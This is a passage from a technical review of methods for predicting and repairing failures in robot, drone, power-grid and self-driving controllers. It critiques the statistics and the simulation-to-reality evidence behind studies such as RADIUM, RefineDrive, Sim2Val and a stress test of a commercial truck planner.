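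This suggests a baseline that the study lacks, in which engineers test the current design on many random disturbances, keep the worst ten, repair the design against those and repeat. For systems that take as little compute to simulate as this one, that method might do as well as the Markov chains. It would stop working once failures became too rare for random draws to find.

### The price of robustness

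On the grid, the algorithm's designs had a higher cost than the baselines' designs in the best case but a much lighter tail of bad cases. J includes generation cost, so the operator pays for robustness every day, even when nothing fails.

Suppose plan A costs 3 units to run and keeps the network within its limits unless two particular lines fail together. If they do, the network exceeds its limits by a total of 0.08, which adds a penalty of 8 and raises the cost to 11. Plan B costs 3.5 units whatever happens. The two lines fail together in 0.25% of cases, so plan A has an average cost of 3.02, and domain randomisation selects it. Repair against predicted failures selects plan B, provided that the sampler has found the pair of lines.

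Both answers depend on the choice of penalty as well as the physics. Plan B would have the lower average cost if the penalty coefficient were above 2,500 instead of 100, so whoever sets the coefficient decides how much avoiding a blackout is worth. A linear penalty is also a poor model of a blackout, because the harm may jump once the network collapses.

Dawson and Fan found that domain randomisation sometimes reached a lower average cost than their algorithm, which they attributed to its easier set of disturbances. For repair, they proposed mixing hard and ordinary cases. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) describes a similar mixture for training a robot hand whose joints can develop faults. The training program keeps a fixed share of episodes free of faults. In the rest, it samples from six kinds of fault and updates their probabilities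 every 500 control steps, so that kinds with less recent success come up more often. The hand therefore practises the faults it handles worst without forgetting normal operation. But because the sampling probabilities don't account for how common each fault is in reality, a rare and difficult fault can take up much of the training.

### Controllers that steer by camera

Dawson and colleagues extended the experiments to controllers that act on camera images:

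| Task | Disturbance | Numbers in y | Weights in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: overtake two vehicles | Actions of the other vehicles | 20 | 64,000 |
| Intersection with crossing traffic | Actions of the other vehicles | 30 | 64,000 |
| Drone among obstacles | Wind and positions of obstacles | 12 | 84,000 |
| Grasping a box or mug | Positions of the object and of a distracting object | 4 | 266,000 |

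The camera tasks are closer to repair in the usual sense, because they start from trained controllers that usually succeed. The search, formation and grid tasks start from random designs, so most of the improvement there is ordinary design work. Domain randomisation was already used to train the camera controllers, so the starting controller serves as the domain randomisation baseline. The other baselines are adversarial gradient descent and Learning to Collide, a gradient-free search for failures that uses reinforcement learning.

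After repair, Dawson and colleagues measured each controller's failure rate on 1,000 random disturbances. Both versions of *RADIUM* achieved low failure rates on the camera tasks. The researchers plot most of their results but give exact figures for one highway controller, which they later tried on a small physical car. It failed in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs (4.4%) before the repair and 6 (0.6%) after it. Allowing for chance, the repair made failures between 3 and 17 times rarer.

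The repaired highway controller drove less aggressively and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. But its task was to overtake, and the published measures are failure rate and cost, which don't show how many overtakes it completed. Part of the improvement may have come from attempting fewer overtakes. The more robust grid plan also involves a trade-off, since it costs more to run.

### Where gradients helped

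On the tasks without cameras, the gradient-based methods had lower failure rates and costs than the gradient-free methods, and even plain gradient descent did better than the gradient-free version of *RADIUM*. On the camera tasks, adversarial gradient descent no longer did better than Learning to Collide, and the gradient-based version of *RADIUM* beat the gradient-free version on only some of them.

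Those results compare methods given equal numbers of simulator runs, not equal time. Dawson and Fan report that gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half, but that computing them typically makes a run take two to three times as long. Together, these figures imply little or no saving in time. The later measurements are more favorable to gradients on some tasks. With gradients, half as many runs would take 57% of the gradient-free time on the large formation task and 64% on the large grid, but 116% on the large search task. On the driving and drone tasks, a run with gradients takes 2.5 to 4.7 times as long, so the gradient-free version could have had correspondingly more runs in the same time.

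The comparison also gives both versions the same step size, which may not suit the random walk. On the grid, the step size for designs is one millionth. Over 1,000 steps, a random walk moves each design number by only about 0.045, even if it accepts every proposal. The penalty's gradient, with a slope of 100, would move it by 0.1 in a consistent direction. The random walk might have done better with larger steps.

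Two of the published claims are hard to interpret. In one sentence, Dawson and Fan list formation flight both among the tasks where the two samplers performed similarly and among those where gradients were much faster. They also report costs up to ten times lower, but the search cost can be negative, so the ratio on that task depends on where zero is set on the cost scale.

### Four seeds and a home-made simulator

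Both studies repeated their experiments with four random seeds. If two methods are equally good, there is a 2.9% chance that all four runs of one beat all four runs of the other. For a single pair of equally good methods, the chance of at least one such result across the twelve environments in *RADIUM* is about 29%. Four seeds are enough to support a pattern that recurs across many tasks, but not a small difference on one of them.

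The camera tasks also depend on a simulator that Dawson and colleagues built themselves, which renders simple scenes with basic lighting. They used it to train the controllers, produce the failures and score the repairs, so a controller that exploited a quirk of the simulator would also have scored better in the test. This is less of a problem for the grid task, whose network data come from the standard package MATPOWER, and for the F-16 task, which uses a published model of the aircraft.

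### Why a repaired design needs a fresh test

Failures predicted for the old design are out of date after a repair, so both studies tested on random disturbances from the prior instead. Reusing the sampling distribution that worked for the old design can also be badly misleading. In the earlier example, tilting the two-sided drone so that it fails above 4 and below −2.2 raised its failure probability from 0.0020 to 0.0139. But with importance sampling from a bell curve centred on 3, the estimate would typically fall from 0.00135 to 0.00003, an apparent improvement of more than 40 times. A thousand plain random gusts would have revealed the increase, with about 14 failures compared with two for the old design.

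A test used to choose between designs also tends to underestimate the chosen design's failure rate. Suppose ten repaired designs all fail 1% of the time, and the engineers try each on 1,000 random disturbances. The best of the ten will typically show only about five failures, so engineers who pick it and report that result will report about half its true failure rate. They need new disturbances to measure the chosen design, and another new set if they study the failures in that test and change the design in response.

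A safer system also needs more runs to estimate its failure rate precisely. With 1,000 runs, the relative error is about 15% for the highway controller's original failure rate of 4.4%, but about 40% for the repaired controller's rate of 0.6%. Estimating the repaired rate with the same relative error as the original would take about 7,600 runs.

Some recent methods build part of this check into the repair. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) concerns robots that act on images and written instructions. An AI coding agent writes a program to get the robot out of a failure, then tries it on a few representative cases and, if it works, on further starting states from the same group of failures. This rules out repairs that fit only the first examples. Checking whether the retrained robot has acquired new weaknesses elsewhere still requires a test over the whole range of conditions.

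### Planning around sampled failures

Engineers can also use predicted failures without changing the controller's weights. The vehicle samples possible failures as it drives and plans around them. Wang and colleagues built such a planner using their diffusion models for the intersection, where errors in a car's view of another car lead to collisions.

The original models take 1,000 denoising steps per sample and need 25 seconds to produce 1,000 samples. For use on the road, Wang and colleagues trained a one-step imitation of each model, which needs 0.28 seconds. At each moment the planner does the following:

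1. It draws 200 sequences of sensor errors likely to cause a collision from the current positions and speeds.
2. It simulates them and keeps the 40 in which the cars come closest.
3. It solves an optimisation problem for the path that keeps the greatest possible distance from every position the other car reaches in those 40 runs.
4. It carries out the first action and starts again.

Near the intersection, where the models no longer apply, the planner reuses its last batch of samples and takes the most cautious action required by any plausible sample.

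The original controller had 29 collisions in 130,000 simulations (223 per million), and the new planner had 11 in the same number (85 per million). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 1.3 to 5 times. The new planner did not make the car slower, as the car failed to reach its destination within the 23 time steps in 85.6% of runs, compared with 86.7% for the original controller. Most runs therefore ended before the car had finished the manoeuvre, and any later collisions would not have been counted.

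It is also unclear how much the failure samples contributed. The planner replaces the original controller with an optimiser and adds a cautious rule for the final approach, and either change alone might prevent collisions. The natural comparison would have been a planner given ordinary random errors instead of failure samples. The samples are slightly out of date, because they show how the original controller would collide, not how the new planner would.

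Another reason for doubt is that the one-step model is weakest when a car comes from the north, where its coverage of real failures is 0.20, against 0.90 for the full model. If the four directions of approach are equally common, the collision rates from plain testing imply that about 25 of the original 29 collisions involved a car from the north, so most of the improvement must have come from that scenario. Perhaps a few typical failures are enough for planning, or perhaps the other changes produced most of the improvement.

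### Retraining driving models on their own failures

Much of the work from 2026 repairs large neural networks without a posterior. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a four-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and outputs a path for the next four seconds. It runs the model on the training scenes of NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded traffic, and collects the scenes in which the model causes a collision or leaves the road.

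For each failure, the simulator supplies a diagnosis, such as when the collision happens and with what. A program then searches a bank of human driving paths for one that is safe in this scene and close to the failed path. The model learns to produce the diagnosis and the corrected path, then is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that is always higher for safe paths than for unsafe ones. On the road, it would receive only the ordinary input, without a failed path to correct.

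The preference for a nearby correction resembles the prior in *RADIUM* that keeps a repair close to the original controller, except that it compares paths instead of network weights. The preference seems to help. On separate test scenes, the overall driving score (out of 100) rose from 87.7 to 88.2 when the model learned from what the human driver had done in the same scene, and to 88.6 when it learned from the nearby corrections. This was despite the corrections scoring slightly lower on average than the human driving, 95.4 against 95.8.

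Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 91.7, and without the correction stage it reached 91.2. So most of the total gain came from reinforcement learning. The correction stage mattered more for safety than the overall score suggests:

| Training | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
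| Correction only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Both | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the car faster and more prone to collisions. With the correction stage, the car made slightly less progress and its collision score was barely better than the original model's, so the safety gain was mainly in staying on the road. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues discard a collision if they cannot reliably locate the other party in the front camera image. They also report single scores without the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths are hard to judge.

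Their method runs the model on recorded scenes and keeps those in which it fails. These scenes are samples from the exact failure distribution, with the recordings as the prior. The original model fails often enough that the method needs no softened target or Markov chain. But it can find only failures that occur in the recorded scenes, and it will find too few as the model improves.

A fixed set of failures also becomes outdated as the policy changes. *AeroRSI* (2026), which concerns drones that navigate by camera and written instructions, describes a training loop that keeps collecting new ones. In each round, the current policy flies all the training routes. For each failure, the program goes back to several earlier moments, spaced ever further apart, and looks for a repair that carries the flight past the point where it failed. It then trains the policy on the repairs that work, while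 preserving the policy's behaviour in situations that need none. Dawson and Fan's algorithm likewise alternates between finding failures and making repairs, but *AeroRSI* uses recorded routes and a filter in place of the sampler.

### How the gains compare

| Method | Use of Bayesian inference | Before repair | After repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RADIUM*, highway controller | Samples both failures and repairs from pseudo-posteriors | 4.4% of runs fail | 0.6% | 1,000 random disturbances |
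| Wang and colleagues' planner | Samples failures from an approximate posterior, then plans for the worst of them | 223 collisions per million runs | 85 per million | 130,000 runs per controller |
| *RefineDrive* | None in the method | Road score 95.8, collision score 98.6 | 98.2 and 98.7 | Separate recorded scenes |

*RADIUM* shows the largest proportional gain, but it also had the easiest starting point. A controller that fails once in 23 runs has common faults, which are easier to remove than faults that appear once in 4,500 runs, as in the intersection study. The three studies also used different simulators, disturbances and definitions of failure. The evidence that Bayesian sampling itself improves repairs therefore comes from the comparisons in which Dawson and his co-authors held the task and the number of runs fixed. In those comparisons, it beat local search and a small fixed set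 of random disturbances, but nobody in these studies compared it with repeated repair on the worst of many random draws.

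## Tests on physical robots and the gap between simulation and reality

The repaired designs in the previous section passed their tests in the same simulators used to predict their failures. Dawson and Fan, and later Dawson and colleagues, also tried a few of them on physical robots. They counted failures for only one robot, a small car.

### Twenty runs of a small car

The car is a tenth of full size and has to complete the highway task from the simulation experiments. One part of its controller follows a planned path, another keeps it from hitting the vehicle ahead, and a neural network steers and accelerates using images from a depth camera. Dawson and colleagues trained this controller in simulation and repaired it with the gradient-based version of *RADIUM*. When they recreated a predicted failure on the real car, the original controller crashed. The repaired controller did not crash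 in the worst case predicted for it.

They then ran each controller on 20 random disturbances from the prior:

| Controller | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 physical runs | 95% confidence interval for the physical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |

Dawson and colleagues describe the repaired controller as five times safer, but this rests on five failures in 20 physical runs before the repair and one in 20 after it. If the two controllers were equally good, six failures in 40 runs would split at least this unevenly 18% of the time (the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test). The result depends heavily on a single run, since the p-value would have been 4.7% if the repaired car had passed all 20. The usual approximation for the ratio of the original failure rate to the repaired one gives a 95% interval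 from 0.6 to 39, so the data are compatible with a repair that made the car somewhat worse and with one that nearly eliminated its failures. An 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 25% to 5% would have required about 60 runs per controller.

The repair probably helped. The drop in simulation is far too large to be chance, and an improvement of that size is likely to carry over to the physical robots to some extent. The physical runs add little evidence about how much carried over.

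The physical tests give much stronger evidence that the simulator was wrong about the original controller, which failed nearly six times as often on the robots as in simulation. If its true failure rate had been the simulated 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 runs would happen only about once in 700 such tests. Dawson and colleagues do not explain the difference. For the repaired controller, one failure in 20 runs is compatible with the simulated rate of 0.6%, but also with a rate many times higher.

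### The search robots and the bottle

The other two physical tests are demonstrations. For the search task, Dawson and Fan used the Robotarium, a laboratory of small robots that researchers can program remotely. They used three seekers and five hiders because larger groups were hard to test in the limited space. With the seekers' paths fixed, the algorithm found paths that let the hiders escape easily. After it improved the seekers' paths, the hiders no longer escaped. In the experiment's caption, Dawson and Fan claim only that the new search pattern leaves fewer hiding places.

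This case is easy to simulate because every robot follows a path planned in advance, and the simulation already included the real robots' speed limit. The test mainly checks that the robots follow their paths accurately enough for the real distances to match the simulated ones.

The pushing task is harder because it involves contact. A camera above the table measures an object's height and radius, a neural network computes how high and how hard to push, and a robot arm pushes the object. Before the repair, the arm knocked over a bottle because the controller did not account for uncertainty about the bottle's centre of mass. After the repair, the arm pushed the bottle aside without tipping it. Dawson and Fan show one failure and one success but report no failure rate.

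Their very simple simulator treats the object as a cylinder on a flat surface and computes whether the push is strong enough to move it and whether the push would tip it over. They point out that this misses some failures, such as when a bump in the table catches the object's edge. It also gives false alarms, because friction drops once an object starts to slide, which can stop it from tipping. The published prior covers objects with a radius of 10 to 25 centimetres and a height of 10 to 20 centimetres. Such objects are much squatter than an ordinary bottle, so unless the figures contain a mistake, the repair worked on an object outside the range it was designed for. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single bottle.

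### What a simulator leaves out

A sampler can find a failure only if some value of y produces it in the simulator. Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and dropped data packets as examples of failures their method cannot predict. No part of y represents a cable, so running more chains for longer would not reveal a loose one.

Such failures also limit what a repair can achieve. Suppose a loose cable brings down the drone from the gust example on 0.5% of flights, whatever the wind. The simulator gives a failure probability of 0.00135, but the true figure is 0.0063. Adding a margin of 1 reduces the simulated probability by a factor of more than 40, to 0.00003, but reduces the true probability by only about a fifth, to 0.0050.

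Unmodelled physics is a subtler problem because the simulator gives a wrong answer rather than no answer. Such errors matter more after a repair than before it, because the repair step looks for designs with a low simulated cost, and some designs score low only because of an error in the simulator. For example, if a simulator checks for collisions every 0.05 seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves half a metre between checks. It can pass through a wall 30 centimetres thick without the simulator registering a collision, so the repair step may favour designs that fly faster.

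Ordinary inaccuracies in the simulator have a similar effect. Choosing the best of several designs favours those whose performance the simulator overestimates, just as it favours those that were lucky in a test. Testing the chosen design under new disturbances corrects only for luck, because the same simulator will overestimate its performance again.

### Does sampling noise protect against quirks?

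Dawson and colleagues argue that the noise in their sampler helps here, because it keeps the search from settling in narrow minima created by quirks in the simulator. A simple example gives this some support. Suppose a design is a single number between 0 and 1, and a bug lowers an otherwise constant simulated cost J by 3 units over a stretch of length 0.01. An optimiser that finds this stretch will stay there, while a sampler that weights designs by exp(−J) will spend only about 17% of its time there. If the bug also requires a second design number to fall within a stretch of 0.01, the share drops to 0.2%.

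The protection depends on the scale of the cost. If the bug lowers the cost by 30 units instead of 3, the sampler will spend nearly all its time in the short stretch. Noise doesn't help against broad errors, because they create no narrow minimum to avoid. If the simulated tyres never slip, for example, every fast design looks safer than it is.

Two steps of the algorithm also weaken the claim. The gradient-based version, which produced the repaired car controller, ends by quenching, so its last rounds have no noise. The algorithm then returns the design with the best score, which favours designs that benefit from simulator errors. To test the claim, the researchers could have repaired a second controller without noise and run it on the car too, but they report no such comparison.

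### Learning the gap from a few physical trials

Another approach is to measure where the simulator is wrong. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, do this with 20 to 30 physical trials. Their method has three steps:

1. Run many simulations, with and without added noise, and mark the disturbances that cause failures.
2. Choose the first physical trials from the region that looks safe in simulation, favouring disturbances that take the robot through a wide range of states. The sampler uses the threshold form from earlier, with the range of states in place of the cost.
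3. Fit a Gaussian process to the simulated failures and the physical results together. Then repeatedly test a disturbance that the model considers safe and that lies far from earlier trials, and refit the model.

The researchers applied the method to a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and to a one-tenth-scale car that follows a winding path. Two numbers described the disturbance for each robot. For the arm, they gave the block's starting position, and for the car, they gave the path's width and the intended speed. The researchers then checked the predictions on 20 new random physical trials per robot.

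| Robot | Physical trials used | Main error in the simulator | Real failures predicted from simulation alone | Real failures predicted with physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 20 | Ignores the limits of the arm's reach | 11% | 89% |
| Car | 30 | Ignores sideways slip at high speed | 36% | 100% |

The percentages for the arm imply that 9 of the 20 test trials failed. The simulation-only model predicted one of these failures and the combined model predicted eight, while false alarms rose from one to two. Although the sample is small, a paired test gives a p-value of at most 0.04 for the improvement in predicted failures, so this is firmer evidence than the physical comparison of the two car controllers.

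The contribution of the simulations is less clear. Only two numbers vary, so 20 or 30 physical trials already cover the space fairly well, and the study doesn't include a model fitted to the physical trials alone. The method also counts simulated failures as real without testing them. Failures were common on both robots, so the results give little evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand runs.

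### Correcting many cheap tests with a few expensive ones

When failures are rarer or disturbances have many components, a few physical trials can't cover the space, and engineers have to get more out of the simulator. *Control variates* are a standard statistical way to do this. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies them to estimating a robot's average performance in reality. The engineers test n disturbances both in reality and in simulation, simulate k more, and compute

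estimated real cost = (1/n) Σᵢ (J_real,i − β J_sim,i) + β · (1/k) Σⱼ J_sim,j

Suppose the drone makes four real flights with an average drift of 2.0. In simulation, the same four gusts give an average of 1.5, but 10,000 random gusts give 1.0, so the four gusts were evidently stronger than usual. With β = 1, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. This is still higher than the simulator's average of 1.0 because the simulator underestimated drift by 0.5 on the four real flights. The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is biased.

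The best value of β, and the resulting variance, are

β = (k/(n + k)) · Cov(J_real, J_sim) / Var(J_sim)

variance = (Var(J_real)/n) · [1 − (k/(n + k)) ρ²]

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated costs. If there are many more simulations than real tests, a correlation of 0.9 makes each real test worth about five. A correlation of 0.5 makes it worth 1.3, and a correlation of 0.15 makes it worth 1.02.

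Pass-or-fail results limit the benefit further. The original car controller failed in 4.4% of simulated runs and 25% of physical ones. Even if every simulated failure were also a real one, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes would be only 0.37, which would cut the variance by only 14%. A continuous cost can do better because it also captures near misses. *Sim2Val* adds a learned function that transforms the simulated results so that they correlate better with the real ones.

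### Choosing which expensive tests to run

Engineers can't tell from an average over all conditions where to look for failures. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same formula locally to choose the next tests. This is a form of *Bayesian experimental design*, in which the results so far determine which experiment to run next. They call the system that is easier to test the *proxy* and the one that is harder to test the *target*.

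For each candidate disturbance y, the method estimates the average target cost in the neighbourhood of y. Too few real tests fall in that neighbourhood to use the formula directly, so the method replaces each J_real with the prediction of a neural network trained on all target tests so far.

A second score steers the search towards new regions. The method groups the disturbances it has already tested into clusters. For a candidate y, let Z be the cluster that y belongs to, or "new" if it belongs to none, and let R be 1 if testing y would reveal a new region and 0 otherwise. The score is the *mutual information*

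I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is therefore the amount by which learning R would reduce the uncertainty about Z.

Each round then works as follows:

1. Keep the candidates with the highest mutual information.
2. Of these, keep the ones whose estimated target cost exceeds J*.
3. Divide the remainder into clusters and test one candidate from each on the target.
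4. Retrain the network and repeat until the budget runs out.

Parashar and colleagues say that the score favours candidates that lie between clusters or far from all of them, but by their published formulas it falls to zero very far from every cluster. There, y almost certainly belongs to "new", so there is no uncertainty left to reduce. With a single cluster and a candidate clearly beyond the tested points, the score is 0.96 bits at a distance equal to the cluster's spread, 0.53 at twice that distance and 0.004 at four times. The method therefore expands outwards from known regions and may be slow to reach an isolated one.

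### One physical robot among four tasks

Only one of the four target systems was a physical robot:

| Task | Proxy | Target | Kind of target | Numbers in y | Target tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, driving | Replay of recorded traffic | Simulation in which the car's actions have consequences | Second simulator | 384 | 170 |
| SIMPLER, grasping a can | Photorealistic simulator | The same kind of simulator with different visual settings and added visual noise | Second simulator | 19 | 70 |
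| Quadruped, following speed commands | Simulated four-legged robot | Unitree Go2 robot | Physical | 3 | 30 |
| KITTI, detecting vehicles | Synthetic copies of road scenes | Recorded images of real roads | Dataset | Not stated | Not stated |

The proxy's run time also limited the search. A proxy run took about 83 seconds in SIMPLER and 2 seconds for the quadruped, so Parashar and colleagues used 110 proxy runs in SIMPLER and 2,000 for the quadruped.

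The researchers report finding up to twice as many failures as competing methods, but most of the gains in their tables are smaller. On nuPlan, about 32% of the new method's tests revealed failures, compared with 27% for the best published competitor and 21–23% for random testing. On the physical robot, the new method found failures in 60% of tests and that competitor in 50%, a difference no larger than the spread between the two repetitions of the experiment. The advantage was clearer for the most severe failures, which occurred in 20% of the new method's tests and none of the competitor's.

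The search found conditions in which the physical robot failed to follow commands, but many of these failures reflect the size of the arena and not a weakness in how the robot walks. The robot walked inside a square of cardboard boxes. When it received a command to move fast, it soon came near a box, switched to obstacle avoidance and stopped, which counted as a failure. The simulated and physical robots also used different walking controllers, so they differed in more than whether they were simulated.

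The proxy's benefit varied between tasks. On nuPlan, where its correlation with the target was about 0.15 in the failure regions, a version that ignored the proxy found slightly more failures than the full method (35% of tests against 32%), but slightly less varied ones. On KITTI, where the correlation was about 0.5, the full method found failures in 24% of its tests, and a version without the proxy found them in 14%. Another version without the proxy, which averaged fewer of the network's predictions, found them in 17%. Averaging more predictions shouldn't make a search worse, so differences of a few points on this task may be noise.

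There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. The two proxy terms in the formula cancel on average, whatever the value of β, so the average estimate depends only on the remaining term. That term contains real results in *Sim2Val*, which makes the estimate correct on average, but here it contains the network's predictions, so the estimate averages out to what the network already predicts. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction doesn't remove the network's bias. They suggest that the proxy helps because it reflects features of the target that y does not describe, but the network's only input is y, so it is hard to see how that information would enter the estimate.

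On KITTI, the search found more failures (32% of tests) without the mutual-information score and the clustering, but their variety, measured by the average distance between them, fell from 0.78 to 0.48. An engineer who wants to know what to repair may prefer fewer failures of more kinds.

### Several levels of simulation

The competing method in those experiments chooses both which disturbance to test and how many resources to use on each test. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues developed it at the driverless-car company Waymo and described it in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024). They started from 44,911 recorded traffic scenes with 32 simulated continuations of each. For each scene, they took the 25th percentile of the time to collision over the 32 continuations. The scene counted as a failure if this value fell below a threshold, as it did for 1% of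 scenes. A full test used all 32 continuations, while a smaller one used five and needed 5/32 as much computation.

The method fits a Gaussian process that estimates each scene's probability of failure, q. The product q(1 − q) is largest when the prediction is most uncertain. At each step, the method picks the scene and type of test that most reduce the average of this product per unit of resources used. After using the equivalent of only 50 resource-intensive tests, it ranks all the scenes, then draws about 2,250 for full testing, giving those with a high q a greater chance of selection.

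These draws contained 51% of all failures, compared with 39% when the search used only expensive tests and 5% for random testing. Sinha and colleagues also report that the estimated failure rate had a variance 15 times lower than with plain Monte Carlo testing, but that baseline seems too weak. The formula for plain Monte Carlo testing gives a squared relative error of 0.044 for this failure rate and sample size. The published figure for the baseline is 0.135, probably because it sampled scenes with random unequal weights. Compared with plain Monte Carlo testing at the error the formula gives, the improvement would be about fivefold.

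Both types of test come from the same simulator, so the study shows how to save computation but not how to correct for differences between simulation and reality. Tests on a physical vehicle could in principle serve as the highest-fidelity level. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022), which also chooses the scenario and the type of test together, suggests that such a method might be used in tests that combine a real car with simulated traffic. But Sinha and colleagues' model initially assumes that a low-fidelity test is as likely to overestimate the result as to underestimate it. The simulator for the small car showed far too few failures of the original controller, and a model with this assumption would need enough paired physical tests to learn that the simulator underestimates failures.

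## A commercial truck planner and a recorded airline breakdown

Most of the driving programs in the earlier experiments were research software. Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, searched for failures in a commercial product, Torc's planner. It generates candidate paths, chooses among them using a hierarchy of rules, and then optimises the chosen path for safety and comfort. It has separate safety overrides. The researchers treated the planner as a black box and connected it to a commercial simulator.

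In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every time step, the search program adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The sequence of errors is the disturbance y, and a run fails if the truck hits the other vehicle. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic that academic studies often use as a planner, collided in 40.1% of random runs. The commercial planner had no collisions.

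### A prior taken from a sensor requirement

Instead of measuring a real sensor, Warner and colleagues assume that position errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and these standard deviations:

- along the road: 1 + 0.02 × distance ahead
- across the road: 0.2 + 0.00625 × sideways distance

If the units are metres, the sensors' typical errors for a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side are 2 metres along the road and 22.5 centimetres across it. The researchers treat these figures as the largest errors that a safety requirement allows, so they argue that a real truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The argument still applies if the company changes its sensors, and the company avoids the expense of measuring each one.

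However, the requirement limits only the size of the errors, not how long they last. The study adds up the log density of each time step, which treats errors at different moments as independent. Under that assumption, the average error over 20 steps would be at least one standard deviation to the left only about once in 250,000 tries. If a real sensor's error stayed constant over those steps, this would happen about once in six tries, even though the errors at each step would be no larger. Warner and colleagues found that a collision in this scenario requires a leftward bias, so a sensor could meet the requirement and still cause more collisions than the simulation predicts.

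Larger errors are also not always more dangerous. A planner might discard an extreme reading but act on a small, steady drift. The upper bound is valid only if reducing the noise never makes a collision more likely, and the study doesn't test this.

### Collisions that random testing missed

The researchers ran 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours and produced no collisions. If the errors follow the assumed prior, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the failure probability of 3/2,000, or one collision in 667 cut-ins. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require three million collision-free runs. At the study's speed and its price of $1.20 per hour for a rented processor, those would take about 4.5 years of machine time and cost $47,000. A company could spread this work over many machines for one scenario, but hardly for thousands.

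Adaptive stress testing (AST), which trains an agent to choose damaging errors, and DiFS, which trains a diffusion model on increasingly dangerous runs, both found collisions:

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Share of test runs with a collision | Average log density of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | None | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
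| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Each search took less than 17 hours, including training. The researchers had also tried 15 combinations of settings for AST, with 300 runs each, and its success depended heavily on the settings. It caused collisions in 96% of runs with a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% with a rate of 0.001 or 0.00005.

AST clearly relied on much less plausible errors than DiFS, so its higher failure rate doesn't make it the better method. If the failing runs of both methods had the same length, the difference in log density would make a typical DiFS failure about 10^599 times as probable as a typical AST failure. The log densities are summed only up to the collision, so differences in length may explain part of the gap. AST's policy also caused a collision in all 100 runs when the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer, and again when they moved it 5 metres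 farther away. This shows that the policy works in similar situations, but not that its errors are likely in any of them.

DiFS's failures had about the same log density as ordinary random runs. This can also mislead, because the errors in a failure can be of ordinary size and still rarely occur in the order that causes a collision. Similarly, a series of 100 fair coin tosses that ends with 20 heads is exactly as probable as any other particular series, but very few series end that way. Neither method estimates the failure probability, so the only available limit on it is the 0.15% from random testing.

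Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more diverse failures than AST. This is plausible given the earlier experiments, but DiFS produced only nine collisions in its 300 test runs and about 24 in training. The researchers also couldn't calculate density or coverage, because random testing had found no real failures to compare with.

The study classifies four of the nine collisions as physically unavoidable and five as planner failures. A collision counts as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's maximum. But on average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Until then, by this measure, the truck could usually still have avoided the collision, so an earlier reaction might have prevented some of these four as well. The label "planner failure" may also mislead, because the planner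 was acting on false positions.

### Three typical noise patterns

A list of failing error sequences doesn't tell an engineer what they have in common. To find out, Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. They applied it to 300 failures from AST:

1. Write each failure as a list of errors, one for each time step, and subtract the average list.
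2. Find the direction in which the remaining lists differ most. This is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.
3. Describe each failure by a few scores, which say how much of each component it contains.
4. Group failures with similar scores using K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest group centre and recomputes the centres.
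5. Turn each group's typical scores back into a list of errors by multiplying the components by the scores and adding the average list.

This gave three noise patterns, which the researchers call "eigenfailures". Replaying the patterns in the simulator reproduced collisions in every scenario tested. The largest entries in the patterns fell just before the collision, which suggests that the planner is most sensitive to errors then.

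For errors along the road, the first three components explained only 40% of the variance, so any pattern built from them leaves out most of the differences between failures. That is still far more than the roughly 7% that three components would explain in 300 examples if the errors at 100 time steps were unrelated.

Explained variance doesn't measure what causes a failure, though. Suppose the drone from the earlier examples meets 100 independent standard normal gusts and fails if their sum exceeds 30. Its failure probability is again 0.00135. Nearly all failures have a sum just above 30, so they hardly differ in the quantity that causes them. PCA on exact failure samples would rank the direction of the sum last, with 0.07% of the variance. The push that brings the drone down would appear in the average list, which PCA subtracts in its first step.

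The last step adds the average back, so the truck patterns may have caused collisions mainly because of what all the failures shared. Replaying the average alone would have tested this. The example also casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that errors along the road matter more than errors across it. They base this partly on the greater variance of errors along the road, but the prior already makes those errors about five times as large at close range.

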